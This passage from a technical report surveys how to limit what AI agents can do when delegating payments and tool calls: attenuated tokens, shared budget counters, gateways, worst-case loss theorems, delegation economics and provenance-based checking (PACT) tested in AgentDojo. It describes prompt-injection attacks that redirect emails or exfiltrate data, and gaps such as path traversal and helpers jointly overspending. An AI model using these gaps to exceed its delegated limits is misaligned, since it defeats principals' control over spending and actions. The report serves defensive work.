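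An action can satisfy a constraint and still do what the constraint was meant to prevent. A rule that a file's path must begin with "/reports/" does not confine the agent to that folder, because the path "/reports/../payroll" also begins that way and leads out of it. Niyikiza's example of a path constraint therefore works out the real location before comparing it. The tool must also interpret the approved value correctly. If the token allows payments to "printer" and someone changes the account number stored under that name, the check will pass and the money will go to the wrong account.

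*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a system in which the principal signs a set of grants. Each grant names a tool, constrains its arguments and determines whether a matching call goes ahead, waits for a person's approval or fails. It can also include a quota, such as a monthly total. The constraint language is deliberately small. It supports equality, lists, numeric ranges, the presence or absence of an argument, and, for identifiers that the system has already validated, prefixes (the first characters of a value). It can't express "no more than 10% above last year's bill" unless someone first works out the figure.

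Racioppi keeps the language small so that an auditor can explain each check in one line, which would be impossible if a constraint could be a program of its own. As a result, some sensible limits can't be written in it. Racioppi plans to measure how many of the rules that pilot customers need can be. This matters because a customer who can't express a limit may leave the argument free. Mandato is still under construction and has no test results.

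Niyikiza's proposal is also at an early stage. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth standards. The IETF lists it as an individual submission that no part of the organization has taken up. Version 01, from 15 June 2026, was still the latest in October and expires on 17 December. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) proposes a similar format. Version 01 of that draft came out in September, expires in March 2027 and is meant to converge with Niyikiza's.

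### The office party as a chain of tokens

For the party budget, Niyikiza's draft would have the payment service sign a token that contains the agent's public key. The agent writes a second token that contains the helper's public key and a hash of the first token, and signs it with its own private key. To make a payment, the helper presents both tokens and a fresh signature over the exact arguments. Whoever checks the request needs only the payment service's public key and doesn't have to contact the service.

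The checker compares the two tokens before checking the payment. The agent's token must allow every value that the helper's token allows.

| Parameter | Agent's token | Helper's token | Subset test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Caterer, florist or printer | Printer | The printer is on the agent's list |
| Amount | 0 to 500 | 0 to 100 | 0 is no lower than 0, and 100 is no higher than 500 |
| Currency | Dollars | Dollars | The values are identical |
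| Message to payee | Any text | Any text | A wildcard is valid because the agent's token also has one |
| Expiry | 6 pm | 3 pm | The helper's token expires no later than the agent's |

All five tests pass, so the helper can pay the printer 80 dollars. It can't pay the florist 80 dollars, although the agent could. If the agent had given the helper a range of 0 to 600, or added a DJ to the payees, the second token would be invalid and the helper couldn't use it for any payment.

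A macaroon keeps the old limit and adds the new one, so the service can check both without comparing them. In Niyikiza's tokens, the new limit replaces the old one, so the checker must confirm that the new one is at least as strict. That is easy for ranges and lists but can be difficult or impossible for more complicated rules. The draft therefore rejects any combination of old and new limits that it doesn't explicitly permit, including some harmless ones. For example, an agent whose token allows every payee except the florist can't narrow it to the printer alone.

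Niyikiza is using automated tools to look for a case in which the comparison accepts a broader token. One tool has checked every case it can build with up to eight constraints and eight values, and found none where this happens. This is good evidence that the basic rules are sound, though the search for a general proof continues.

The table includes a minimum of 0 because, with only a maximum, a payment of minus 80 dollars would pass the range check, and the payment software might handle it in an unexpected way. *Concordat* (2026), which describes software for coordinating agents, reports a similar bug. An early version accepted negative budgets, so an agent that gave a helper a negative budget increased its own.

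Narrowing a token doesn't cancel the original. On the OAuth mailing list, a reviewer named Neil asked what would stop a helper from reusing the broader tokens it receives in the chain. At payment, the fresh signature stops this, because the helper can't use the agent's token without the agent's private key. But the agent can still use its own token, and so can anyone who steals its key. Asor recommends that tokens at the end of the chain last only seconds or minutes, and provides an optional list of cancelled tokens. Niyikiza relies on short lifetimes and leaves cancellation to other systems.

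Agents that create things pose a further problem because the original token could not have listed those things. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent system whose designers proved several of its delegation rules. The obvious rule, that no helper can have more authority than the first agent's stored permissions, was false in their system. Helpers inherit access to code branches that their parent created, and the first agent's stored permissions don't include these branches. The designers proved a weaker rule that allows for this inherited access.

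### Two helpers who obey their limits and overspend

The 500-dollar limit applies to each payment. Niyikiza states that the tokens do not restrict how many times an agent uses them, so the helper could pay the printer 100 dollars ten times. For irreversible actions such as payments, the draft requires the checker to store every signature it has accepted. This stops a thief from reusing an old request, but the helper can still make repeated payments by signing a new request each time.

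The office manager probably meant 500 dollars for the whole party. Suppose the agent gives one helper a budget of 400 dollars for the caterer and another 300 dollars for the florist. Both budgets pass the subset test because each is below 500 dollars. If both helpers spend their full budgets, the party costs 700 dollars.

The test compares each child with its parent but not with the other children. If the holder of a token with budget B makes n children from it, each child can have a budget of up to B. Together they can spend up to n × B, so ten helpers could spend 5,000 dollars. Stricter signatures wouldn't help, because the caterer's checker receives only the chain that leads to the first helper and can't detect a second one. Asor's draft limits the length of a chain but leaves the number of children to whoever runs the system.

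*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) introduces Invocation-Bound Capability Tokens, which combine an agent's identity, its limits and a record of its work. In the paper's main example, a person gives an agent a budget of 500 cents, and the agent gives a research helper 100. Software rejects any attempt to raise the helper's budget above 500. But each token contains only a fixed ceiling, and Prakash explicitly leaves tracking the spending to the system that runs the agents. When the helper finishes, it can add its actual cost to the record, though by default nobody verifies that figure.

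Prakash also tried six attacks on the tokens, a hundred times each, and all 600 attempts failed. The attacks included a forged token, an expired one and a helper using a tool it hadn't been given. The repetitions add little evidence, since the software should give the same answer every time. None of the attacks involved two helpers spending one budget, so these results have no bearing on the party.

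One solution is to divide the money instead of copying the limit. If the agent gives the first helper 300 dollars, its own budget falls to 200, and it can't give the second helper more than that. *Concordat* works this way. L3M treats the money as a loan, refuses any loan larger than what the parent has left, and returns the loan when the helper finishes. In symbols, the children's budgets b₁, b₂ and so on must satisfy

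b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

whereas the subset test requires only that each of them be at most B.

Dividing a budget can block payments that the principal would have allowed. With 300 dollars for the caterer and 200 for the florist, a catering bill of 320 fails even if the flowers cost only 100. Something must also still record how much of the 300 dollars the first helper has spent. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that an ordinary number is unsuitable for this because software can copy it and spend both copies. An earlier system, Token Budgets, prevents such copying within a single program. The paper's protocol extends the protection to programs on different machines and covers crashes and actions whose outcome is unknown. If a payment request times out, for example, a system that assumes the payment failed and restores the money could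 pay twice.

The other solution is a shared counter, which keeps one running total, like AP2's, for all the helpers. If they have already spent S dollars, a payment of x dollars passes only if S + x ≤ 500. The helpers can then divide the money according to the actual bills. *FactGate* (2026) uses a shared ledger like this to limit how much information an agent and all its helpers can together extract from a database. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also keeps cumulative limits in infrastructure that the agents don't control, including limits on cost and on actions that can't be undone.

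The counter must check and record each payment in one indivisible step. Suppose the helpers have spent 300 dollars of a 500 dollar limit, and two requests for 150 arrive at the same moment. If both checkers read the total before either updates it, both calculate that 200 dollars are left and approve, bringing the total to 600. A shared counter also removes one of the main advantages of these tokens, that a service can check them without contacting anyone. Racioppi's quotas raise the same issue, and Mandato still lists how they should work when an agent delegates among its open design questions.

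### Limits inside payment credentials

Payment companies already keep running totals, so a card or payment token is a natural place to set a budget. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe released in September 2025, creates a payment token for a single checkout. After the buyer approves a basket in ChatGPT, OpenAI sends the card details to the merchant's payment provider, along with the merchant's identity, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The provider returns a token that works only within those limits.

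This arrangement mainly restrains the merchant, because the merchant charges the token. The merchant can't charge 80 dollars if the maximum is 50. Unlike an open AP2 mandate, the arrangement is not meant for buyers who are away. The token would offer little protection against an agent that persuaded the buyer to approve the wrong camera.

A virtual card is a card number that an issuer creates without a physical card, and a company can get a separate one for each agent or job. Stripe's card-issuing service can cap single payments and the total over a period, and restrict the card to certain categories of merchant. The cap on the total works across shops because every payment request reaches the same issuer. If both helpers in the party example used one card with a lifetime limit of 500 dollars, the issuer would refuse the payment that took them over it. If each had their own card, the manager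 would have to keep the sum of the two limits at or below 500 dollars. Merchant categories are less precise, because a card restricted to supermarkets can still buy gift cards there.

In the MetaMask Delegation Framework, from the company behind a cryptocurrency wallet, the owner of an account signs a delegation with a list of conditions, and a small program on a blockchain enforces each one. Ready-made programs can limit the recipient, the time, the number of uses and the total amount of a token transferred. If any condition fails, the whole transaction fails. A delegation with no conditions gives full control of the account, so the owner has to remember to add them, as with AP2's optional constraints.

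The framework's total-amount condition solves the problem of the two helpers. When a helper makes a payment, the blockchain checks the conditions of every delegation in the chain, including the agent's own. Payments by either helper add to a single counter for the agent's 500-dollar limit. A blockchain processes transactions in order, so two payments can't both use the last 200 dollars. However, this works only for assets on the blockchain, and most caterers want to be paid in ordinary money.

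### Where the check happens

The same 500-dollar limit can give very different protection depending on which component enforces it.

| Place of the check | What it can see | What it can miss | If an attacker controls the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | The user's request, the plan and the proposed action | Spending by other agents | A check in ordinary code survives a fooled model, but not a takeover of the whole program |
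| A gateway between the agent and its tools | Every tool call that passes through it, with its arguments | Actions by another route, and what a service does after accepting a call | The limits hold if the agent has no other way to reach the tools |
| The service that performs the action | The actual basket, file or account, and its own past dealings with the agent | Spending at other services | The limits hold if the service is honest and checks them |
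| The settlement layer (card issuer, bank or blockchain) | The payee, the amount, the time and the running total | Usually the item and the user's request | The limits hold for this card or account, even against a dishonest shop |

A gateway depends on complete mediation, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that every access must be checked. In Mandato, the tools accept connections only from the gateway, so an agent cannot connect to them directly.

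In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) tested a gateway of this type. They assumed that an attacker could fool the model but couldn't tamper with the gateway, its rules or its keys. For each tool call that passes its checks, the system issues a short-lived token that works for a limited number of calls. They ran 949 simulated attacks in banking, travel and office tasks, with and without the gateway. The gateway cut the attackers' success rate from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and from 33.23% to zero with the newer GPT-5.4.

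The gateway also blocked some legitimate work. Without any attack, the share of tasks that the agents completed fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. The researchers wrote the rules after reading the tool descriptions and the users' tasks, which most companies would struggle to do as thoroughly. They also did not test attacks adapted to the gateway. Some attacks still succeeded against GPT-4o, either because the attacker wanted only a misleading reply, which no check on tools can stop, or because the rules did not protect an argument or mark a source as untrusted.

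AGENTCAP's published rule language can require that a payment's recipient come from a trusted source, but it can't set a maximum amount. Its "budget" limits the number of calls, so a budget of one call would stop ten payments to the printer but wouldn't stop one payment of 10,000 dollars. For delegation, it again requires that each child's budget not exceed its parent's, which alone doesn't prevent two children from together exceeding the parent's budget.

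The service can check things that a gateway can't, such as whether the printer's invoice matches the order. But each service can check only its own transactions, so the caterer can't tell what the florist has charged. A card issuer can stop their combined charges from exceeding the total, but it can't distinguish 80 dollars for invitations from 80 dollars for business cards.

Even when every check works, an attacker who takes over the agent can do anything its token allows. In the party example, the attacker could spend all 500 dollars, but only by paying the caterer, the florist or the printer. An outside thief would gain nothing unless one of the three was an accomplice or refunded the money to a different account. For this protection to work, the payee list and the total must be enforced outside the agent's control. The card issuer is the obvious choice to enforce the total. If the issuer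 can restrict only categories of merchant, a gateway has to check the payee list, and it must be the only component that has the card number.

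## Formal results on caps, counts and free parameters

The most a principal can lose through an agent's payments depends on the cap on each payment, the number of payments allowed and the balance of the account. The arithmetic is simple, and the figures here are this report's own. With a cap of c dollars, n permitted payments and a balance of B dollars,

worst-case loss = min(c × n, B)

The earlier AP2 example allowed twelve payments of at most 50 dollars. Suppose the buyer also names two shops and the account holds 3,000 dollars.

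| Limits | Most the buyer can lose | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap, count and payee list | 600 dollars | The two shops |
| No cap | 3,000 dollars, possibly in one payment | The two shops |
| No count | 3,000 dollars, in 60 payments | The two shops |
| No payee list | 600 dollars | Anyone |

Leaving out either the cap or the count has the same worst case, an emptied account, but a missing count gives the buyer more time to react. If only the count is missing, a buyer who blocks the card after three payments of 50 dollars has lost 150 dollars. Without a cap, the first payment can empty the account.

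The payee list doesn't change the sum, but it affects how much of the money comes back. A camera shop that received 600 dollars has probably sent some cameras, which the buyer can return. A thief has sent nothing and may already have moved the money. If the shop refunds 90% and the thief's bank recovers 10%, the same 600 dollars costs the buyer 60 dollars in one case and 540 in the other. (Both percentages are hypothetical.)

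This arithmetic counts every payment as a possible loss. A company that pays its suppliers through an agent has to spend most of the money anyway, so it needs to know how much could go to the wrong recipient.

### Four payouts and one permitted change

*ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for batches of payments. In its example, a finance agent must make four payouts, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. Before leaving, the payer approves the original recipient and one alternative for each payout, and allows at most one change of recipient in the whole batch. This gives five approved plans, one with no change and four with one change.

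The business later chooses one of the five plans, but the payouts are due before the payment service can verify which one. Meanwhile, the permissions for all eight possible payments remain valid. An attacker who controls the agent can't forge a payment but can combine payments from different plans.

The researchers measure the damage as "wrong-payment principal", the total of all completed payments that don't belong to the chosen plan. ("Principal" here means a sum of money, as in banking, and not the person the agent acts for.)

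Suppose the chosen plan changes the recipient of the 12-unit payout. The payer could have enforced the one-change rule with a cap on the total amount that goes to alternative recipients, or with a count that allows only one such payment. The cap must be at least 12 to allow the chosen plan.

| Payout | Correct recipient | Worst attack under a cap of 12 | Worst attack under a count of one |
|---|---|---|---|
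| 12 | Alternative | Original (wrong) | Original (wrong) |
| 4 | Original | Alternative (wrong) | Alternative (wrong) |
| 4 | Original | Alternative (wrong) | Original |
| 4 | Original | Alternative (wrong) | Original |
| Wrong units | | 24 | 16 |

The count stops the attacker after one change, but the cap lets the attacker change all three small payouts, because they add up to exactly 12. Every unit in the batch then goes to the wrong recipient, so the cap adds no protection here beyond the 24-unit total.

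No other rule can guarantee a loss below 16 with the same information. The attack in the last column is the approved plan that changes the second payout. If the business had chosen that plan, an honest agent would have sent the same four requests with the same signatures. The service can lose 16 units if it accepts them and will sometimes block an honest agent if it refuses. Refusing at random doesn't help, because the payer wants every approved plan to go through every time.

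### The two theorems

The first theorem extends this argument to a batch of n payouts with at most q changes. Let aᵢ be the amount of the original payment for payout i and bᵢ the amount of its alternative, which may be different. Let I be the payouts that should have changed but went to the original recipient, and J the payouts that changed but shouldn't have. With a count of q, the largest possible loss is

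D = the maximum of (sum of aᵢ over I) + (sum of bⱼ over J)

where no payout is in both I and J, and neither contains more than q payouts. I can't be larger than q because the chosen plan has at most q changes, and J can't be larger because the counter stops the attacker. An attacker can always reach D by carrying out the approved plan that changes the payouts in J when the business has chosen the one that changes those in I. Any rule that lets every approved plan finish on time therefore has a worst case of at least D, and the count achieves it.

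The second theorem compares the count with a single cap on the total amount going to alternative recipients. It assumes that a change affects only the recipient and that the attacker has time to submit any mixture of payments. Let

- H be the sum of the q largest payouts, which is also the lowest cap that lets every approved plan finish;
- K be the largest total that some of the remaining payouts can reach without exceeding H;
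- S be the sum of the q largest remaining payouts, or of all of them if there are fewer than q.

The worst cases are then

cap: H + K

count: H + S

In the example, H is 12, K is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 and S is 4, which gives the 24 and 16 in the table. K is never smaller than S, so the count is never worse. The two controls tie whenever K equals S, which always happens if the payer permits no changes, all payouts are equal, or at least half of the payouts may change. In the last case, the attacker can misdirect the whole batch under either control.

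When q of n payouts may change, and q is less than half of n, limiting the count can reduce the worst case by at most (n − 2q) / (2(n − q)). For four payouts and one change, the maximum reduction is one third, which is the reduction from 24 to 16 in the example.

The theorem also covers only one shared cap. Several overlapping caps can enforce the same limit as a count, though a count is much easier to write. In the example, a cap of 4 on every pair of small alternatives and 12 on every pair that includes the large one would block any second change.

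The payer can reduce the loss further by delaying payouts that aren't urgent until the service can verify the plan. If only some payouts must go out early, the lowest achievable worst-case loss is the sum of the 2q largest early payouts, or of all of them if there are fewer than 2q. If the 12-unit payout can wait and the three small ones can't, the worst case falls from 16 to 8. It is 12 if only the 12-unit payout is urgent, and zero if everything can wait.

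### How much the count saves in tests

Zheng and colleagues had no records of real payment batches in which recipients changed, so they took amounts from existing data and invented the recipients, permissions and changes. The largest set contained 356,613 amounts from AMLSim, IBM's bank transaction simulator for money laundering research. In batches of 16, 32 and 64 payments, where up to a quarter of the recipients could be changed, the total worst-case loss was 16.23% to 16.88% lower with the count than with the cap. On 1,980 amounts from two files of scripted payment scenarios, the reduction was 10.12% to 12.52%.

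They also kept the scenarios' original sequences of payments instead of regrouping the amounts, and allowed one change in each. Over these 760 sequences, the reduction was 2.69%, and the two controls tied in 474 of them. In AMLSim batches of 64 with one permitted change, the reduction was 1.32%. These smaller figures seem closer to what an ordinary business would see, since a quarter of its suppliers would rarely change their bank details at once. The researchers call the study exploratory because they added larger batches and more permitted changes after earlier results showed small gains.

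All these percentages compare one shared cap with one count. The worst case is higher when a batch has neither control and only its total amount and number of payments are limited. In the AMLSim batches with a quarter of recipients changeable, adding the count to those limits reduced the worst case by about 30%.

Another test used the MetaMask Delegation Framework, which can enforce both controls. The batch had eight payments and allowed at most two changes, which makes 37 approved plans. All 37 went through under each control. The worst wrong payment fell 13.74%, from 93,962 to 81,056 test wei (a wei is the smallest unit of the cryptocurrency ether). The test shows that existing software can enforce the count. It used local accounts and no real money, so it did not measure how often attacks would occur.

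The analysis matters only if old permissions can still work while nobody can verify the current plan. This does happen. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit of the City University of New York, which had issued a second payment but had not yet stopped the original check when someone cashed it. The university never recovered the 544 dollars. This one case doesn't establish how common the problem is with AI agents. AP2's safeguards against overlapping mandates could prevent it in some systems, but the researchers have not tested their method with AP2.

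The count also depends on having one reliable counter for every route by which the agent can pay, and on the payer listing the right alternatives. An attacker can use up the one permitted change first. The genuine correction then fails, and the payer has to sort out a late payment as well as a wrong one.

### How much freedom to give an agent that knows more

The agent in ActWithin may be under an attacker's control. Economists have mostly studied a milder problem, in which the agent knows more than the principal but wants something slightly different. The principal can restrict the agent's choices but can't reward or fine it for what it chooses. Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984) is the starting point for much of this work.

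*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) describes Holmström's standard case. In dollars, the right amount to spend on a job is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the agent learns what it is. The principal's loss is the square of the error, so an error of 20 dollars is four times as bad as an error of 10. The agent judges errors in the same way, but its target is always b dollars above the right amount. The principal's best policy is to let the agent spend any amount up to a cap. Under these assumptions, the best cap is 100 − b for any b up to 50.

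| Agent's bias | Best cap | Average loss with no limit | Average loss with the best cap | Average loss if the principal fixes 50 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars | 90 dollars | 100 | 87 | 833 |
| 30 dollars | 70 dollars | 900 | 540 | 833 |
| 50 dollars | 50 dollars | 2,500 | 833 | 833 |

With a bias of 30 dollars, letting the agent choose freely works worse than fixing the amount, but letting it choose up to a cap works better than either. The cap of 70 dollars makes the agent spend too little when a job needs 95. The principal accepts this because without the cap, the agent would overspend on jobs that need somewhat less, and that would cost more. At a bias of 50 dollars, the agent always spends up to the cap, so the principal might as well fix the amount.

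Kleiner (2022), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, notes that economists have used results of this kind to explain managers' spending caps, price ceilings and maximum tariffs. However, a simple range is best only under certain assumptions. Anesi and Seidmann found that if there are only finitely many possible situations, the best set of options can have gaps, because a biased agent would use the omitted values as compromises.

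Suppose a job needs either 0 or 100 dollars, and the agent's bias is to spend 30 dollars more than the job needs. If the agent can spend anything up to 100, it will spend 30 on a job that needs nothing. If it can spend only 0 or 100, it will spend 0 on that job, because 0 is closer to 30 than 100 is, and it will spend 100 on a job that needs 100. Allowing only these two values therefore produces the right decision every time, which no range can do.

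### Limits that tie several choices together

Most of AP2's constraints bound one parameter at a time, which may not be the best approach if the same private information affects two decisions. Koessler and Martimort (2008), in *Multidimensional communication mechanisms*, studied an agent that makes two decisions and has the same target for both. The principal's targets are higher, by a different amount for each decision. As in Holmström's case, losses are squared errors and the agent's target is equally likely to be anywhere in a range.

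Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel. Its target for each is the same amount, between 0 and 100 dollars, but the traveller wants it to spend 10 dollars more on the flight and 30 more on the hotel. If the traveller limits each booking separately, the best limits are minimums of twice these extra amounts, 20 dollars for the flight and 60 for the hotel. The average loss over both bookings is then 627.

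The traveller could instead require the hotel to cost exactly 20 dollars more than the flight, and set a minimum of 30 dollars for the flight, and therefore 50 for the hotel. This reduces the average loss to 587. The agent has to raise or lower both amounts together, and the required gap gives the traveller some of what they want on the hotel without a high minimum.

Tying choices together doesn't always help. If the two biases are 20 and 40 dollars, separate minimums lead to a loss of 1,040, while the best simple rule for tying them together leads to a loss of 1,080. Koessler and Martimort's optimal rule does better than both. It makes the agent choose a point on a curve that pairs each flight price with a particular hotel price. The agent never gets its preferred amounts, and its choice always depends on what it knows. *Optimal delegation with multi-dimensional decisions* (Koessler and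 Martimort, 2012), the published version of this work, describes how the gap between the two decisions gets the agent to reveal its information, at some loss. Such a curve would be hard to explain to a traveller on an approval screen, unlike a rule such as "20 dollars more for the hotel".

When two categories share a budget, a limit on one can also protect the other. Galperti (2015), in *Delegating Resource Allocation*, found that a principal may want to limit spending even in a category where the agent has no bias. For example, if an agent tends to overspend on flights, a minimum for meals can stop it from taking the extra money out of the meal budget.

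For a long series of decisions, the principal can cap the average. Frankel (2016) showed in *Delegating Multiple Decisions* that a cap on a weighted average can be exactly optimal if the agent's biases are constant. According to Kleiner, the exact result assumes squared losses and needs drawn independently from the same normal distribution. For other distributions, the cap comes close to the ideal outcome as the number of decisions grows.

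If two jobs should cost 30 and 70 dollars, an agent with a bias of 10 dollars per job wants to spend 40 and 80. A cap of 90 on each job would change nothing. A cap of 100 on the total makes the agent cut 10 dollars from each job, which gives the right amounts. If the jobs should have cost 50 and 70, the same cap would leave each 10 dollars short. With many independent jobs, expensive ones tend to balance cheap ones, so the principal can predict the right total much more accurately.

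All these rules assume that the principal knows the agent's bias, which few people could state for a language model. An earlier paper, *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011), instead looks for the rules that do best under the worst preferences the agent might have. If the agent has the same bias on every job but the principal doesn't know its size or direction, the best rule fixes the total. An agent that must spend exactly 100 dollars on the two jobs will choose 30 and 70 whether it would prefer to overspend or underspend.

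Fixing the total fails if the agent prefers moderate amounts, because it could then spend $50 on each job. A stricter rule gives the agent a list of amounts and lets it decide only which job gets which. This works only if the agent sees all the jobs first and agrees that jobs with greater needs should get more. For three jobs in Holmström's setting, the best list is $25, $50 and $75. With N jobs, the best list achieves (N − 1)/(N + 1) of the improvement that perfect decisions would bring over spending $50 on every job, which is half for three jobs and 90% for nineteen.

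*Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, shows that for a single decision, setting the same cap for every type of agent is optimal if large errors hurt the principal enough.

None of these models covers an agent that makes plain mistakes, and a language model may not have preferences stable enough to count as a bias. Prompt injection fits the models even less well because it can give the agent an entirely new aim. A cap chosen for a bias of 10 dollars then protects the principal only by limiting the worst-case loss. The models also work best for amounts. Recipients have no natural order, so the principal has to list the acceptable ones instead of setting a cap.

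### Goals that leave something out

An agent can also work against the principal's interests because its instructions are incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a person who cares about L attributes of the world but gives a machine a goal that mentions only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs. Each attribute can't fall below a set minimum.

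The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the system to increase only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

Suppose the four attributes have illustrative starting values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and none can fall below 0. Moving resources toward the first two, revenue and engagement, helps at first, and utility reaches its maximum of 20 if all four attributes reach 5 at the same time. But the system has no reason to stop there, so it continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are 0. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

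Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the machine's optimisation settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. Their second theorem applies when, roughly, a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Utility then eventually falls below any given level, however low, provided that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

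A capped parameter falls between a mentioned attribute and an unmentioned one. Suppose the buyer asks for the best camera and caps the price at 50 dollars. The goal still gives the agent no reason to save money, so the money left over is an unmentioned attribute, but the cap keeps it from falling more than 50 dollars below the starting balance. The first theorem still applies, and the agent will spend the full 50 dollars if the last few buy even a slightly better camera. The second theorem's unlimited loss can no longer come from the price.

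A cap protects only the attribute it limits, and a payment mandate can limit only what its constraints can express. The buyer may care about privacy, the returns policy and whether the seller is honest, as well as the price. If the agent can get a better camera by giving the seller the buyer's contact list, a cap on the amount won't prevent that.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if a machine keeps every attribute left out of its goal constant, and its goal matches how the person values the rest, any improvement in the goal is a real improvement for the person. A buyer can come close to this by fixing the camera model, the shop and the delivery date, and asking for the lowest price. Each dollar the agent saves is then a real gain, unless the shop offers a cheaper used camera under the same model name or charges for returns. The result applies only if the fixed parameters determine everything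 else the buyer cares about, and the researchers acknowledge that keeping a large, unknown set of attributes constant is difficult.

They also considered a person who updates the goal at regular intervals. These updates guarantee improvement if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts, and always works on the attributes that matter most at the time. A weekly review of an agent's grocery orders might meet these conditions, but a single large payment leaves no time to update the goal.

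Both theorems describe a machine that pursues its goal as far as possible. A shopping agent that compares only 20 offers may stop long before it does much harm. The theorems become more relevant as agents search more widely, because an agent that compares 20,000 offers is more likely to find one that is excellent in every respect the buyer mentioned and terrible in the others.

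## Experiments on where an argument's value comes from

The limits described so far restrict which values a parameter can have. Software can also restrict where a value comes from. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to boss@company.com. The body of the email has to depend on the page, but the recipient must not, or anyone who can edit the page could redirect the email. The user could prevent this by writing a list of allowed addresses, but a rule that the recipient must come from the user would prevent it without a list.

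To enforce such a rule, software needs each value's provenance, a record of the sources that determined it. Several research groups have built systems that keep this record and check it before each tool call. Most of them test their systems in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where an agent works with a bank account, a travel booking service, the messaging app Slack, or an office's email, calendar and files.

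*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the environment with 97 user tasks and 629 security tests, which combine those tasks with attackers' goals. A user might want the agent to summarize unread emails, while an attacker wants it to send the calendar to an outside server. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as an email or a file. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), fixed code then determines what the agent did by inspecting the simulated accounts and mailboxes, so no language model has to judge the outcome. The environment is small. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) counts 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals in the banking part.

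### Six roles and four levels of trust

The email example comes from *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a checker called PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts). In PACT, every tool has a contract that gives each argument one of six roles.

| Role | Examples | Usual requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Recipient, account, web address, file path | Must come from the user or a more trusted source |
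| Command | Program to run, query that changes a database | User or trusted, depending on the tool |
| Credential | Password, access key | Trusted |
| Content | Message body, summary, report | Can come from outside |
| Selector | Filter, search handle, identifier of an object | Depends on the tool |
| Control | Setting such as "overwrite" | Strict unless the contract says otherwise |

PACT also gives every value one of four levels of trust:

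trusted > user > tool output > external

Constants from the agent's own software are trusted. The user's instructions have the "user" level, and structured results from internal tools come next. Web pages, emails and retrieved files are external because an attacker could have written them.

Each value has a tag with three parts: its origins (O), its level of trust (τ) and any checks it still has to pass (B). When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags:

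merge((O₁, τ₁, B₁), (O₂, τ₂, B₂)) = (O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂)

A value made by combining two others keeps all their origins and outstanding checks, and takes the lower of their trust levels. If the agent writes the email body from the user's instructions and the text of the page, the body has two origins and external trust.

Before each call, PACT checks that every argument has enough trust for its role, has no origins on its forbidden list, and has passed all outstanding checks. If any argument fails, PACT blocks the call. The email to boss@company.com goes through because the recipient came from the user and the body, as content, can be external. If the agent takes the recipient from the page instead, that address has external trust, so PACT blocks the email whether or not the page looks malicious.

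The list of origins catches attacks that the trust level can miss. If the agent passes text from a web page through a tool that reformats it, the result may have the higher "tool output" trust level, but its origins still include the page. When Fan and colleagues switched off this record of earlier steps in a controlled test, PACT blocked 80% of attacks, down from 100%.

A user may want to use an outside value, such as an address from a company's contact page, for a sensitive argument. For these cases, PACT has an optional mode that lets a trusted procedure certify a value for a particular role. The certificate doesn't erase the value's origins, and the agent can't use the certificate for an argument with another role.

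### Why one decision per call is not enough

Fan and colleagues prove that PACT can do something a "flat" monitor can't. A flat monitor labels each tool high or low. It blocks a call to a high tool if any argument isn't trusted enough, and allows every call to a low tool. The proof compares two emails.

| Email | Source of recipient | Source of body | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's task | User | Web page | Allow |
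| The attack | Web page | Web page | Block |

If the monitor sets a high requirement for the whole email tool, it blocks both emails, because both bodies come from the web. If it sets a low requirement, it allows both. Either way it makes one mistake, while PACT gets both right by setting different requirements for the recipient and the body.

The reasoning is sound, but it applies only to monitors that fit the definition of flat. A monitor that can identify which argument has low trust isn't flat, even if it lacks PACT's roles and contracts.

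### Perfect labels and automatic labels

The researchers first tested PACT with correct roles and provenance supplied in advance. It made no mistakes on 17 scenarios, nine legitimate and eight attacks. They compared it with their versions of two 2025 systems. Their version of CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, stopped all eight attacks but also blocked six legitimate actions. Their version of FIDES, which labels data by trust and secrecy, blocked three legitimate actions and missed five attacks. Because the researchers designed the scenarios around the conflict in the proof, and built both comparison systems to evaluate each call as a whole, PACT's perfect score mainly confirms that the software applies its rule correctly. PACT also made no mistakes on 30 attacks written after the contracts were final.

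In practice, a person or a program has to supply the labels. In a test on AgentDojo, PACT generated contracts for 74 tools from their descriptions and inferred the provenance of each value. It looked first for exact matches with earlier text, then for simple transformations of it, and used a language model for cases that were still unclear. On the three models that the researchers call the strongest, PACT blocked every attack, and the agents completed 38.1% to 46.4% of the tasks.

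| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | With CaMeL | With PACT | Attacks that succeeded with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 1 of 27 |
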